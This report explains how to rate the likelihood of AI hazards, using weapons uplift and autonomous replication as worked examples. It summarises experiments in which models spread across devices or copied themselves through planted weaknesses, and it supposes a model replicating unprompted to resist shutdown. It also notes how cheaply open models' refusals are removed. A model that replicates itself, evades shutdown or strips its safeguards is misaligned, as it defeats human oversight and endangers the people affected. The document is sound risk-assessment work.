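# Assigning likelihood to AI hazards that depend on capabilities no model has yet shown

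## Likelihood ratings and capabilities no model has shown

Risk assessment means working out in advance what could cause harm, how bad the harm would be and how probable it is. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, reactors and weapons. AI developers, and the government institutes that test their models, now do it for AI systems. Some of the gravest hazards they assess depend on abilities that no model has yet shown, a difficulty that aircraft engineers face less often.

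Two of these hazards serve as running examples. In novice weapons uplift, an untrained person uses an AI system to make a biological or chemical weapon and succeeds where they would have failed with other tools. "Uplift" is the increase in the person's chance of success over what those other tools give. In autonomous replication, a model obtains computing resources, runs copies of itself and keeps them running without human help.

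In this report, a hazard is a possible source of harm, or a possible course of events leading to harm, described before it has happened. Severity is the size of the harm. Likelihood is the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period. Assessors commonly combine the two in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other, where each cell has a rank such as "medium" or "high". Risk matrices have well-known flaws, but many organisations still use them to record their judgements.

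### A standard scale

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) contains a widely used matrix of this kind. It defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, so a condition that does not yet exist can qualify. Its definition of a mishap is too narrow for AI assessment, because it covers only unintentional harm and environmental harm from planned events. A person who makes a weapon with a model's help intends the harm, so applying the matrix to misuse extends it beyond the standard's definition.

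Severity runs through four categories, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic begins at a single death or a loss of $10 million, which puts a fatal forklift accident and a pandemic in the same column. Likelihood runs through six levels:

| Level | Wording for a single item | Example probability band | Rank if the harm is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often in its life | 1 in 10 or more | High |
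| Probable (B) | Will occur several times in its life | 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime in its life | 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible in its life | 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that it may never occur | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |
| Eliminated (F) | Incapable of occurring | None | Eliminated |

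These bands come from the 2012 text; AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, dates the current issue to 27 September 2023. The Department offers the numbers as guidance in a non-mandatory appendix, though the mandatory part also puts "improbable" at generally less than one in a million. The Department prefers representative frequency data where they exist and otherwise directs assessors to the verbal descriptions.

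The table's verbal descriptions and numerical probabilities agree only if the probabilities are measured per some unit that an item's life contains many of, such as a flight hour. An event with a probability of 1 in 200 over an item's whole life is hardly "likely to occur sometime" in that life. The appendix allows the denominator to be flight hours, missile firings, miles driven, years of service or the life of one item. Choosing a unit is routine for a missile, but it is far from obvious for an AI model, where the unit could be a conversation, a model or a year of the whole industry. Changing the unit can shift a hazard by several levels.

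Level F is for hazards that somebody has removed, and the Department forbids assessors to reach it through training, warnings or protective equipment. A hazard that depends on an ability no model has shown does not belong there, because nobody has removed it.

### What a likelihood usually rests on

Observed frequency is the most direct basis for a likelihood rating. If a valve has failed 12 times in 100,000 flight hours, the assessor has a rate. If an event has never happened, the count of zero gives surprisingly little information about its rate. Suppose three years pass without a single case of harm from a replicating model. If every year carried the same risk, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual probability as high as 63%. To support a rating of "improbable" from a clean record alone, an assessor would need about three million units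 of exposure. The years also differ, because models in the third year can do things that models in the first could not.

Related events do have frequencies. Botnets, networks of hijacked devices under an attacker's control, are common, and one called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Assessors can use such counts to help estimate the baseline risk, which is the probability of the same harm without the AI capability, but not how much the capability would add to it.

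The second usual ground for a likelihood rating is a failure model of the system. An engineer lists the parts, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the figures. If a process needs ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others, the process succeeds about 35% of the time. For autonomous replication, RepliBench, a set of 86 test tasks built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, provides a list of parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), replicating onto other computers, and persisting there for long periods. The list lacks probabilities that would hold in a real attempt against defended machines. It may also be incomplete. When the UK's AI Security Institute presented the same tests, it expressly declined to claim that success on every component would guarantee replication from start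 to finish.

This method is hard to apply to software even without AI. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its standard that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Instead of probability, the Department rates how much control the software has over dangerous hardware, from full autonomy to none, and combines that rating with severity to set how much analysis and testing the software must undergo. This is sensible, but the Department notes that the resulting table is not an assessment of risk, so an AI assessor who follows it will know how much analysis and testing to do but still won't have a likelihood.

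That leaves expert judgement, on which ratings of such hazards mostly depend. Experts calibrate their estimates by comparing them with outcomes, and here there are none yet. Their disagreements are also hard to interpret, because they are often answering different questions. On 12 October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published experiments suggesting that small models may be months away from replicating across cheap household devices. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, said that he would have put the worrying date at around the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic's staff probably know things he does not. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a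 hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. They could both be right, because Canal was estimating when a capability would arrive and Martin was judging whether the experiments amount to a security crisis. Neither gave a likelihood of harm. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Geo News that nobody yet knows that likelihood, except that it is neither zero nor certain.

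Canal's concession raises another problem. The people with the best information about coming models work for the companies that build them, and outsiders have some reason to discount what those companies announce. An assessor has to consider both what these people know and how their interests might bias what they say.

### Three meanings of "not demonstrated"

When a report states that nobody has demonstrated a capability, it may mean any of three things, which affect the likelihood quite differently.

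A model may lack the capability altogether, so that no prompting or tools would enable it to do the task. That model poses no present danger of this kind, and the estimate depends entirely on whether a later model gains the capability within the period.

The capability may instead be present but not elicited. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Testers may stop well short of that limit if they have little time or the model refuses the task, and the tests then miss a hazard that already exists. A failed test looks the same whether the capability is absent or hidden. In Anthropic's October experiments, smaller models that could not finish the job could have asked a larger model for help but made no meaningful use of that option. This could be a real limit of small models, or better instructions might have fixed it. Partly because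 these possibilities are hard to tell apart, some developers add safeguards once they cannot rule a capability out, without waiting for proof that it exists.

Lastly, a model may have shown the ability only in a test environment. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, put several models in a closed network of computers and instructed them to find weaknesses and copy themselves to another machine. Some did, taking along both the weights and the surrounding software, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. The researchers had planted the weaknesses. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security who took no part, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring in a real company could make the outcome look far less frightening. He added that an intruder who sends 100 gigabytes across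 a company's network for each new machine is easy to notice. Success rates in the Palisade test rose from 6% to 81% in a year for Anthropic's frontier models, by one expert's account in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, but a higher score against planted weaknesses doesn't answer O'Reilly's objection. The test shows that the ability exists, but not how well it would work against real defences.

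### Where the two hazards stand in late 2026

The evidence on autonomous replication is richer. Anthropic's October report is the most instructive part of it, because its experiments demonstrated several parts of the ability but never combined them in one model.

One experiment tested whether a small model could get AI software running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure of a model's size), set up a working server on eight of nine types of machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could host a model. The researchers spread Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, over fifteen Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or a thousand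 tokens in about 43 minutes, so an attacker who needed long chains of reasoning from it would wait a long time.

The experiment closest to the hazard itself used eight simulated Android devices on a network. An agent driven by GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, moved from device to device through a debugging port that the researchers had left open without a password. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. This was not autonomous replication, because neither model involved copied itself. GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic describes the result as an upper bound on real-world success because the open port made the break-in trivial.

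So the only models that can complete the sequence do not fit on the devices. Small models can do many of the steps separately but struggle to get from start to finish, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. This agrees with the older RepliBench results, in which models did well at obtaining computing resources and poorly at replicating onto machines and keeping access to them. Anthropic reasons that a spreading model would be hard to stop because there is no central point to switch off. But when internet providers quarantined customers infected by the Mirai botnet, they cleaned up 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% without notification, though this is evidence about ordinary malware. Anthropic's researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman say in Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*, "We don't yet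 have a full rogue replicator." They roughly project that small models will reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Novice weapons uplift is harder to assess, and the newest institute work addresses only one small part of it. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AI Security Institute, 26 October 2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test built with the organisation SecureBio. It measures whether a general coding agent can rebuild specialised biological AI tools, which predict the structure of proteins or design new molecules, from the limited information their developers have published. Some developers withhold part of a tool's method or data, in some cases to limit misuse. An agent that succeeded would weaken that barrier, but its success would not show that an untrained person could use the rebuilt tool, let alone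 make anything with it in a laboratory.

Uplift is also a difference between two success rates, so testing the model by itself cannot measure it. If 30% of novices finish a laboratory task with a model's help and 25% finish without it, the uplift is five percentage points. Researchers can stage all of autonomous replication on an isolated network and see whether it succeeds. But no responsible institute will ask volunteers to make a working weapon, so for weapons uplift researchers can test only harmless stand-ins for parts of the work. They will always have to infer from those tests how much a model would help with a real weapon. This capability could quite possibly exist for some time without anyone demonstrating it.

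### One hazard, two ratings

Suppose an employer asks two competent assessors, A and B, to each rate the same entry in a risk matrix, "a model replicates without human help and causes at least one death". Both have read and accept the October experiments. The harm is catastrophic by the Department of Defense's definition, so they only have to judge its likelihood.

Assessor A considers the models that exist today. The small ones cannot finish the sequence, the large ones cannot live on the devices, and real targets have more protection than an open port. A puts the probability below one in a million and enters "improbable". Assessor B considers the next three years. B thinks there is an even chance that some model able to do the whole job appears in that time, and a 1% chance that it then causes a death before the three years are out. Half of 1% is 1 in 200, and B enters "occasional". (The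 figures are invented, but nothing in the evidence makes them silly.)

The two entries differ by at least a factor of a thousand. In the matrix, A's rating makes the hazard a medium risk and B's makes it a high one. This matters in practice because the standard requires formal agreement from the users' representative before anyone accepts a high risk, but not a medium one. One could reasonably object that A's one in a million is too confident, given how little a failed test proves, but A and B would still disagree if A raised the rating to "remote".

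The standard's wording gives some support to both A and B. Assessors are supposed to judge a hazard "at a given point in time", which favours A, but the levels are described by what happens over the life of an item, which favours B. A might well answer "occasional" if asked about the next three years, and B might answer "improbable" if asked about today's models. Their employer sees two contradictory ratings for one hazard, and the matrix doesn't record which models or years each assessor had in mind.

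## Stating the hazard so that it can be given a probability

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to find gaps like those in the entry that assessors A and B rated. They imagine reading the statement to a clairvoyant who knows everything that will ever happen. The statement is clear enough to have a probability only if the clairvoyant can answer yes or no without asking what the assessor meant.

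The entry "a model replicates without human help and causes at least one death" fails the clairvoyant test badly, because the clairvoyant would have to ask by what date, whether copies inside a researcher's own network count, and whether the person who first started the model counts as human help. The probability of a statement that passes the test can still be very hard to estimate. But if two assessors then give different numbers, they disagree about the world and not about what the statement means, and evidence can settle the disagreement.

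Stating a hazard in terms of uplift causes a subtler problem. Suppose the statement is that a novice makes a weapon with an AI system and would have failed without it. Even a clairvoyant, who knows everything that will happen, could not confirm that the novice would have failed. The assessor therefore has to define the event without the comparison and estimate the baseline risk separately.

A usable hazard statement generally specifies seven things: the harm and its size, the actor, the capability threshold, which models count, the period, the safeguards assumed, and the baseline risk. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the hazard becomes possible or much more likely.

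### "AI helps build a weapon"

This statement is already true. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram reports that they used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal. None of these cases reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. The statement therefore has a probability of one, but that doesn't help an employer assess the hazard people worry about.

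The estimated probability depends most on the size of the harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts' median estimate was a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Here, the harm is an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, the size the same institute chose for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

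Specifying the actor lowers the probability again. The 62% covers far more than terrorism. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, and they put deliberate weaponisation in a second tier. Restricting the actor to one person or a small group with no more than a bachelor's degree in science also excludes state programmes and trained virologists.

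A hazard statement has to replace "helps" with something a tester can measure. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a numerical example of a capability threshold. In it, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also enables them to plan a worrying attack. Testers could approach the first part with what the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps with and without the model. If AI systems reach the threshold, the estimated chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. AI accounts for only 0.85 percentage points of that 1.0%, because the baseline is 0.15%. These figures are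 rough because they come from a simple model that relies partly on expert judgement.

The period matters almost as much as the size. A constant risk of 1.0% a year comes to nearly 10% over ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that if a major AI-driven harm event occurs at all, it has a one-in-four chance of occurring by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the 62% by these chances gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

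The assessor must also choose which models the statement covers. A company rating its own product considers one model, while a government needs to consider all of them, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. The probability for "any model" can never be lower than for "our model". The computer scientist Stephen Casper says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that open systems stay about six months behind closed ones. If he is right, limiting the statement to open-weight models matters a great deal over one year and very little over ten.

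The safeguards an assessor can assume depend largely on which models the statement covers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company judges the likelihood of severe harm with its own safeguards taken into account, which is sensible for a model it controls. Casper says that removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that anyone can find 15,000 models with their refusals already removed on the sharing platform Hugging Face. If the statement covers any model, the assessor should assume that a determined person can get one without safeguards.

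The revised statement might read: "During 2028, one to five people, none with more than a bachelor's degree in science, release a pathogen they made by following instructions from any AI model, and the epidemic kills more than 100,000 people by the end of 2029." The assessor also records the chance of such an epidemic, with the same actors and dates, if no model reaches the threshold.

This wording would still count one question about sterilising glassware as following instructions. An assessor could keep adding conditions, but each one can only lower the event's probability or leave it unchanged. With enough of them, the result is a tiny probability for a scenario that nobody would recognise as the hazard. The list of events also leaves some out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main limit of current risk analysis is its inability to list the catastrophic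 events that might deserve a probability. Keeping a broad entry such as "any AI-assisted attack that kills more than 100,000 people" alongside the narrow ones partly addresses this.

### "A model replicates itself"

Some models have already done this in Palisade Research's test. The statement needs at least these repairs:

| Gap in the wording | One way to fill it | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|
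| "A model" | Any model, open-weight ones included | Raises it, compared with one developer's models |
| "Itself" | The copies have the same weights as the original | Lowers it, and excludes the October experiment in which a large model installed a small one |
| Where | At least 100 computers whose owners have not agreed | Lowers it sharply, because no laboratory test counts |
| "Without human help" | After the first instruction, nobody supplies machines, passwords or repairs | Lowers it, but still includes a criminal who releases the model on purpose |
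| How long | Some copies are still running after 30 days | Lowers it, because defenders have time to remove them |
| By when | The end of 2029 | Raises it with every year added |
| Harm | At least one death, or $1 billion in damage | Lowers it, because copies can spread without doing either |

Other people control most of the safeguards here, such as device passwords and internet providers' quarantines of infected customers. The statement should assume that these safeguards stay as they are unless the assessor has a reason to expect them to improve. The baseline is the probability that ordinary malware causes a billion-dollar loss, which is well above zero.

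With the table filled in, A and B would have to rate the same models over the same years. They may still disagree, usefully, about whether small models will improve fast enough.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and colleagues, Harvard's Belfer Center, 15 October 2026) applies this method to terrorism. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the paper counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These cut-offs come from the definitions of a critical incident or critical risk in certain AI laws. They are a good choice because regulators may have to decide whether an event meets them anyway.

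Casper's definition resembles the Forecasting Research Institute's but covers different events, so a probability estimated for one can't be used for the other. A terrorist cyberattack that did $5 billion in damage and hurt nobody would be major under Casper's definition but fall far short of the Institute's $100 billion threshold. An accident in an AI-run power grid that killed 60 people would count under the Institute's definition but not Casper's, since no terrorist was involved. Casper's wording also doesn't specify how much the AI must have contributed before an attack is "AI-enabled", which even a clairvoyant would need to know to judge whether an event qualifies.

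The paper ends with nine predictions, which the group calls falsifiable, about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Committing to them in advance prevents anyone from quietly adjusting them afterwards. But they can be proved wrong only after an attack, so they don't help much in estimating how likely one is in a given period.

Some of Casper's forecasts in the interview would pass the clairvoyance test more easily than others. He expects a very large incident to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An incident involving a well-protected closed model would prove him wrong, but after an attack almost everyone would conclude that the protection had been poor. He could fix this by naming in advance the safeguards that count as good, and he lists plausible candidates: training the model to refuse, monitoring its inputs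 and outputs, and monitoring users. He also says that something will happen "eventually", which no date can refute. He guesses that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. This forecast is much better and lacks only an agreed test.

### How developers word their thresholds

AI developers publish capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and a developer whose model reaches one must add safeguards or at least argue that the model is safe. Few of these thresholds are worded so that an assessor could use them as hazard statements and give them a probability.

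Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Even a clairvoyant couldn't judge whether an AI had met this threshold without knowing how much help is significant. The higher one, for novel weapons, has footnotes that make it far more precise. The weapons must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team using the AI might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the AI must replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. The AI's contribution is compared with what would be possible using only the best models of 2023, whereas most thresholds give no baseline.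 Whether an AI "functionally" replaces a specialist is still a judgement.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to passing. It is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly owes a lot to automation. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, so doubled progress means 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one.

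An earlier version of Anthropic's threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) reports that readers could take this to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and the company reworded it in April to mean the former. In July it revised the threshold again, partly to make clear that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company has told investors that it may soon reach the threshold and may fail to notice in time. If Anthropic itself may not notice, outsiders have little chance of scoring a forecast about it.

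OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. The High threshold for hacking adds some detail, including the automation of complete cyber operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A tester could score this automation, given an agreed list of targets. The High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities is less precise. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices.

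Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the same structure. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. The Forum's example of such a capability uses Anthropic's phrase "significantly help", so a threshold worded that way fails at the same point.

Developers have largely stopped using autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the ability level it had first specified called for such safeguards. OpenAI lists replication among the areas for which it is still developing threat models and tests. An assessor who rates replication will therefore have to write the hazard statement from scratch.

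Companies have reasonable arguments for loose wording. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests change too often to lock in. A loose threshold also lets a company act before it is sure. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a model has critical hacking ability under its framework. That is a sound reason for caution, but it describes what the company knows rather than what the model can do, so a clairvoyant could not score it as a claim about the model. Vague thresholds are defensible as triggers for safeguards, but an assessor has to make them more precise before assigning a likelihood.

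### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold, however well worded, does not specify how likely harm is. If a company reports that its model can guide a novice through a synthesis, it has described what the model can do, but not how many people would try or how many would be caught. A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept.

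Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, they suggest thresholds such as a limit, in percentage points, on any increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to do a given amount of damage. This specifies the harm, the actor and the comparison with a baseline, but it would still need a time period and a list of the models it covers.

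Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because they concern what people care about. But risk estimates for AI are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Capability is easier to test. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

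The lone-attacker estimate can show how the conversion works. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a rise of 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of such an epidemic (an invented figure). The estimated rise is 0.85 points if the share of graduates who can synthesise the pathogen increases by 10 percentage points. If the risk grows in proportion, the regulator's limit corresponds to an increase of about 1.2 percentage points in that share. A clairvoyant could say whether a model had crossed this capability threshold, but a tester would struggle to, because if 5% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need more than 10,000 volunteers to detect so small a change reliably. If the original risk estimate is wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the right threshold could be anywhere from a quarter of a point to six points.

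## Splitting the estimate into emergence and harm after emergence

A hazard statement that includes a capability threshold covers two cases, one in which some model reaches the threshold within the period and one in which none does. Harm is more likely in the first case, and its overall probability is the average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by the chance of each case. An assessor can therefore estimate separately whether the capability will emerge, meaning that it first appears in some model by a stated date, and how much harm would follow if it did.

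Let P(E) be the chance of emergence, b the chance of the harm if no model reaches the threshold, and d the amount that emergence adds to that chance. The weighted average is (1 − P(E)) × b + P(E) × (b + d), which simplifies to:

P(harm) = P(E) × d + b

In words, this is the baseline risk plus the chance that the capability emerges times the amount by which it would raise the chance of harm. Suppose the chance of a billion-dollar loss to malware is 30% without a replicating model and 35% with one, and such a model has a 50% chance of emerging. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below unless a source is named.) The estimate is then 30% plus half of 5%, or 32.5%. An assessor who multiplies by 35% instead of 5% counts half the baseline twice and gets 47.5%.

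### Counting only the years that remain

The formula is exact, but d is easy to get wrong because it depends on how much of the period remains when the capability emerges. Suppose the capability has an even chance of emerging within three years, and harm then occurs at a rate of 2% a year. The probability of harm over three full years is 5.8%, and half of that is 2.9%. This estimate is too high because the capability would have three full years to cause harm only if it emerged today.

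The table below divides the 50% chance of emergence by year. It assumes that if the capability has not yet emerged, it has the same 20.6% chance of emerging each year.

| Year of emergence | Chance | Average time left | Chance of added harm in that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.6% | 2.5 years | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Second | 16.4% | 1.5 years | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Third | 13.0% | 0.5 years | 1.0% | 0.1% |

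The products add up to 1.6%, a little over half of the first answer. If the capability emerges within the three years, it does so after 1.33 years on average, which leaves only 1.67 years for harm to occur.

The same calculation works with moments instead of years. Let T be the end of the period, f(t) the density of arrival dates (how the chance of emergence is spread over time), and λ the yearly rate of added harm after emergence. In a very short time Δ, the chance of escaping harm is 1 − λΔ. Multiplying many such slices together over s years gives e^(−λs), so the chance of harm in s years is 1 − e^(−λs). A capability that emerges at time t has T − t years left, and the added risk is the sum over all arrival dates:

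P(added harm) = ∫ f(t) × (1 − e^(−λ(T−t))) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

With a constant rate of emergence h, the integral is (1 − e^(−hT)) − h/(h − λ) × (e^(−λT) − e^(−hT)). An even chance of emergence within three years gives h = 0.231 a year, and the result is again 1.6%. To get the total risk, the assessor adds the baseline for the whole three years. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) also uses processes with constant average rates, to model how false alarms could start a war between the United States and Russia.

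The two methods agree more closely over a longer period. With the same rates over ten years, the simple product gives 16% and the timed form 11%. The shape of f(t) can matter more than the length of the period. Two forecasters may both give a 50% chance of emergence within three years, but if one expects it in the first year and the other in the third, the added risk is 2.4% under the first forecast and 0.5% under the second. An assessor should therefore ask forecasters for a spread of dates as well as a single probability.

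In the Department of Defense's matrix, 2.9% and 1.6% both count as "probable", so this correction often leaves the rating unchanged. It matters when the estimate is near the edge of a band or a regulator has set a numerical limit. Assessor B in the earlier example needed no correction, because B's 1% was already the chance of a death in whatever remained of the three years. Holding λ constant is a larger simplification, because the yearly risk could rise as more people learn to use the capability or fall as defenders adapt. An assessor with evidence for either can let λ change with time.

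### From existence to access

A model kept inside a company's laboratory doesn't help a would-be weapon maker. For weapons uplift, the period of risk starts when such a person can use the capability, so the estimate also needs a factor between emergence and harm for the chance that someone dangerous gains access, given that the capability exists.

This could happen if the developer releases the model with safeguards that users learn to get around, if somebody steals the weights, or if another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that dangerous abilities could spread from closed models to open ones before anyone has developed adequate safeguards.

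Even a short delay in access reduces the risk over a short period. If open-weight models are six months behind closed ones, as Casper estimates, and attackers can use only open-weight models, access within three years requires emergence within two and a half. The chance of that is 44%, and the added risk in the example falls from 1.6% to 1.2%. But if λ came from an estimate that already accounted for the difficulty of obtaining a model, including the delay would count that difficulty twice.

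Any one of these ways of gaining access is enough, so the estimate should use the chance that at least one happens. Suppose that during the period there is a 30% chance that safeguards fail, a 10% chance of theft and a 60% chance of an equivalent open-weight model. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4), or about 75%. Multiplying the three probabilities would instead give 1.8%, the chance that all three happen, and adding them would give 100%, as if access were certain. The three are probably not quite independent, because a careless company is more likely both to have its weights stolen and to release a model with poor safeguards.

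### Replication without a misuser

For weapons uplift, the last factor is conditional misuse, the chance that people use the capability to cause the harm, given that it exists and they have access to it. An assessor who used only this factor for autonomous replication would miss two other ways replication could start. A model might begin copying itself without being told to, perhaps because more computers would help with a long task. Or a person might release a replicating model out of curiosity or to prove a point, without intending harm, and then lose control of it.

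Unprompted replication also changes the access step. The model is already running inside the developer's network, so it could start copying itself during testing, before any release or theft. The period of risk then starts at emergence, and keeping the model in-house does not prevent this kind of harm.

The yearly rate λ is therefore a sum with one term for each way that replication could start. Each term is the rate of starting multiplied by the chance that the copies go on to do the stated harm. Suppose unprompted replication happens at a rate of 1% a year and one case in ten leads to a death or a billion-dollar loss, while criminals launch replicating models at 4% a year and half of those cases lead to such harm. The first term is 0.1% and the second is 2%. With these figures, training that made models better behaved would hardly change the total, but better defences on other people's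 computers might halve it. An assessor who thought criminals had easier methods available would get a much lower total.

### What the split gains

Estimating whether a capability will emerge and estimating whether it will then cause harm require different knowledge. Machine-learning researchers can study how fast models improve on the relevant tests, but they have no special knowledge of how many people want to start an epidemic. Criminologists, biosecurity specialists and network defenders know more about such threats but less about AI progress. Anyone who estimates the final probability directly therefore has to guess at least one of the two factors.

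The split also shows why people disagree, and can reveal disagreements that a single estimate hides. Suppose two assessors both put the added risk at 1%. One gives the capability a 50% chance of emerging and a 2% chance of leading to harm if it does. The other reverses these probabilities. If a test then demonstrates the capability, the first assessor's estimate rises to 2% and the second's to 50%.

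*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how 22 organisations, including oil companies, environmental groups and state agencies, disagreed for decades about how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a shared model focused their discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 backed the same plan. This account comes from people who build such models professionally, and decommissioning an oil platform is much better understood than an AI-assisted epidemic. The example is still decent evidence that people who disagree about an outcome can make progress by discussing its parts.

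### What the split hides

Some causes affect both factors. Fast AI progress makes emergence within the period more likely, and it also makes harm after emergence more likely because defenders have had less time to prepare. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the chance of emergence is 80% and the chance of harm afterwards is 5%. With slow progress, they are 20% and 1%. Multiplying the averages, 50% and 3%, gives 1.5%, but the true figure is 2.1%, the average of 4% in the fast case and 0.2% in the slow one.

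The formula is still correct, but 3% is the wrong number to put in it. The chance of harm given emergence is 4.2%, because progress was probably fast if the capability has emerged. Experts estimating harm should therefore imagine a world in which the capability has appeared, along with whatever else is probably true of that world. This is easy to miss when separate groups estimate emergence and harm, because the group estimating harm may never discuss AI progress.

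The split can also leave out harm from models that never reach the threshold. The Boko Haram members who used AI to improve their bombs did not need a model that could guide a novice through a synthesis. Two abilities that are each below their thresholds might also be dangerous together, and a partly trained chemist might need less help than a novice. If the assessor sets the baseline as the risk in a world without AI, neither term of the formula includes these cases. To include them, the baseline has to be the risk if no model reaches the threshold but weaker models are still in use.

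Research on fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, suggests that people seldom notice such gaps on their own. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people different versions of a tree for the event "a car fails to start". People were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out, and they judged a cause more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A car is a familiar machine, so it would be surprising if people were better at noticing missing branches in a diagram of AI hazards.

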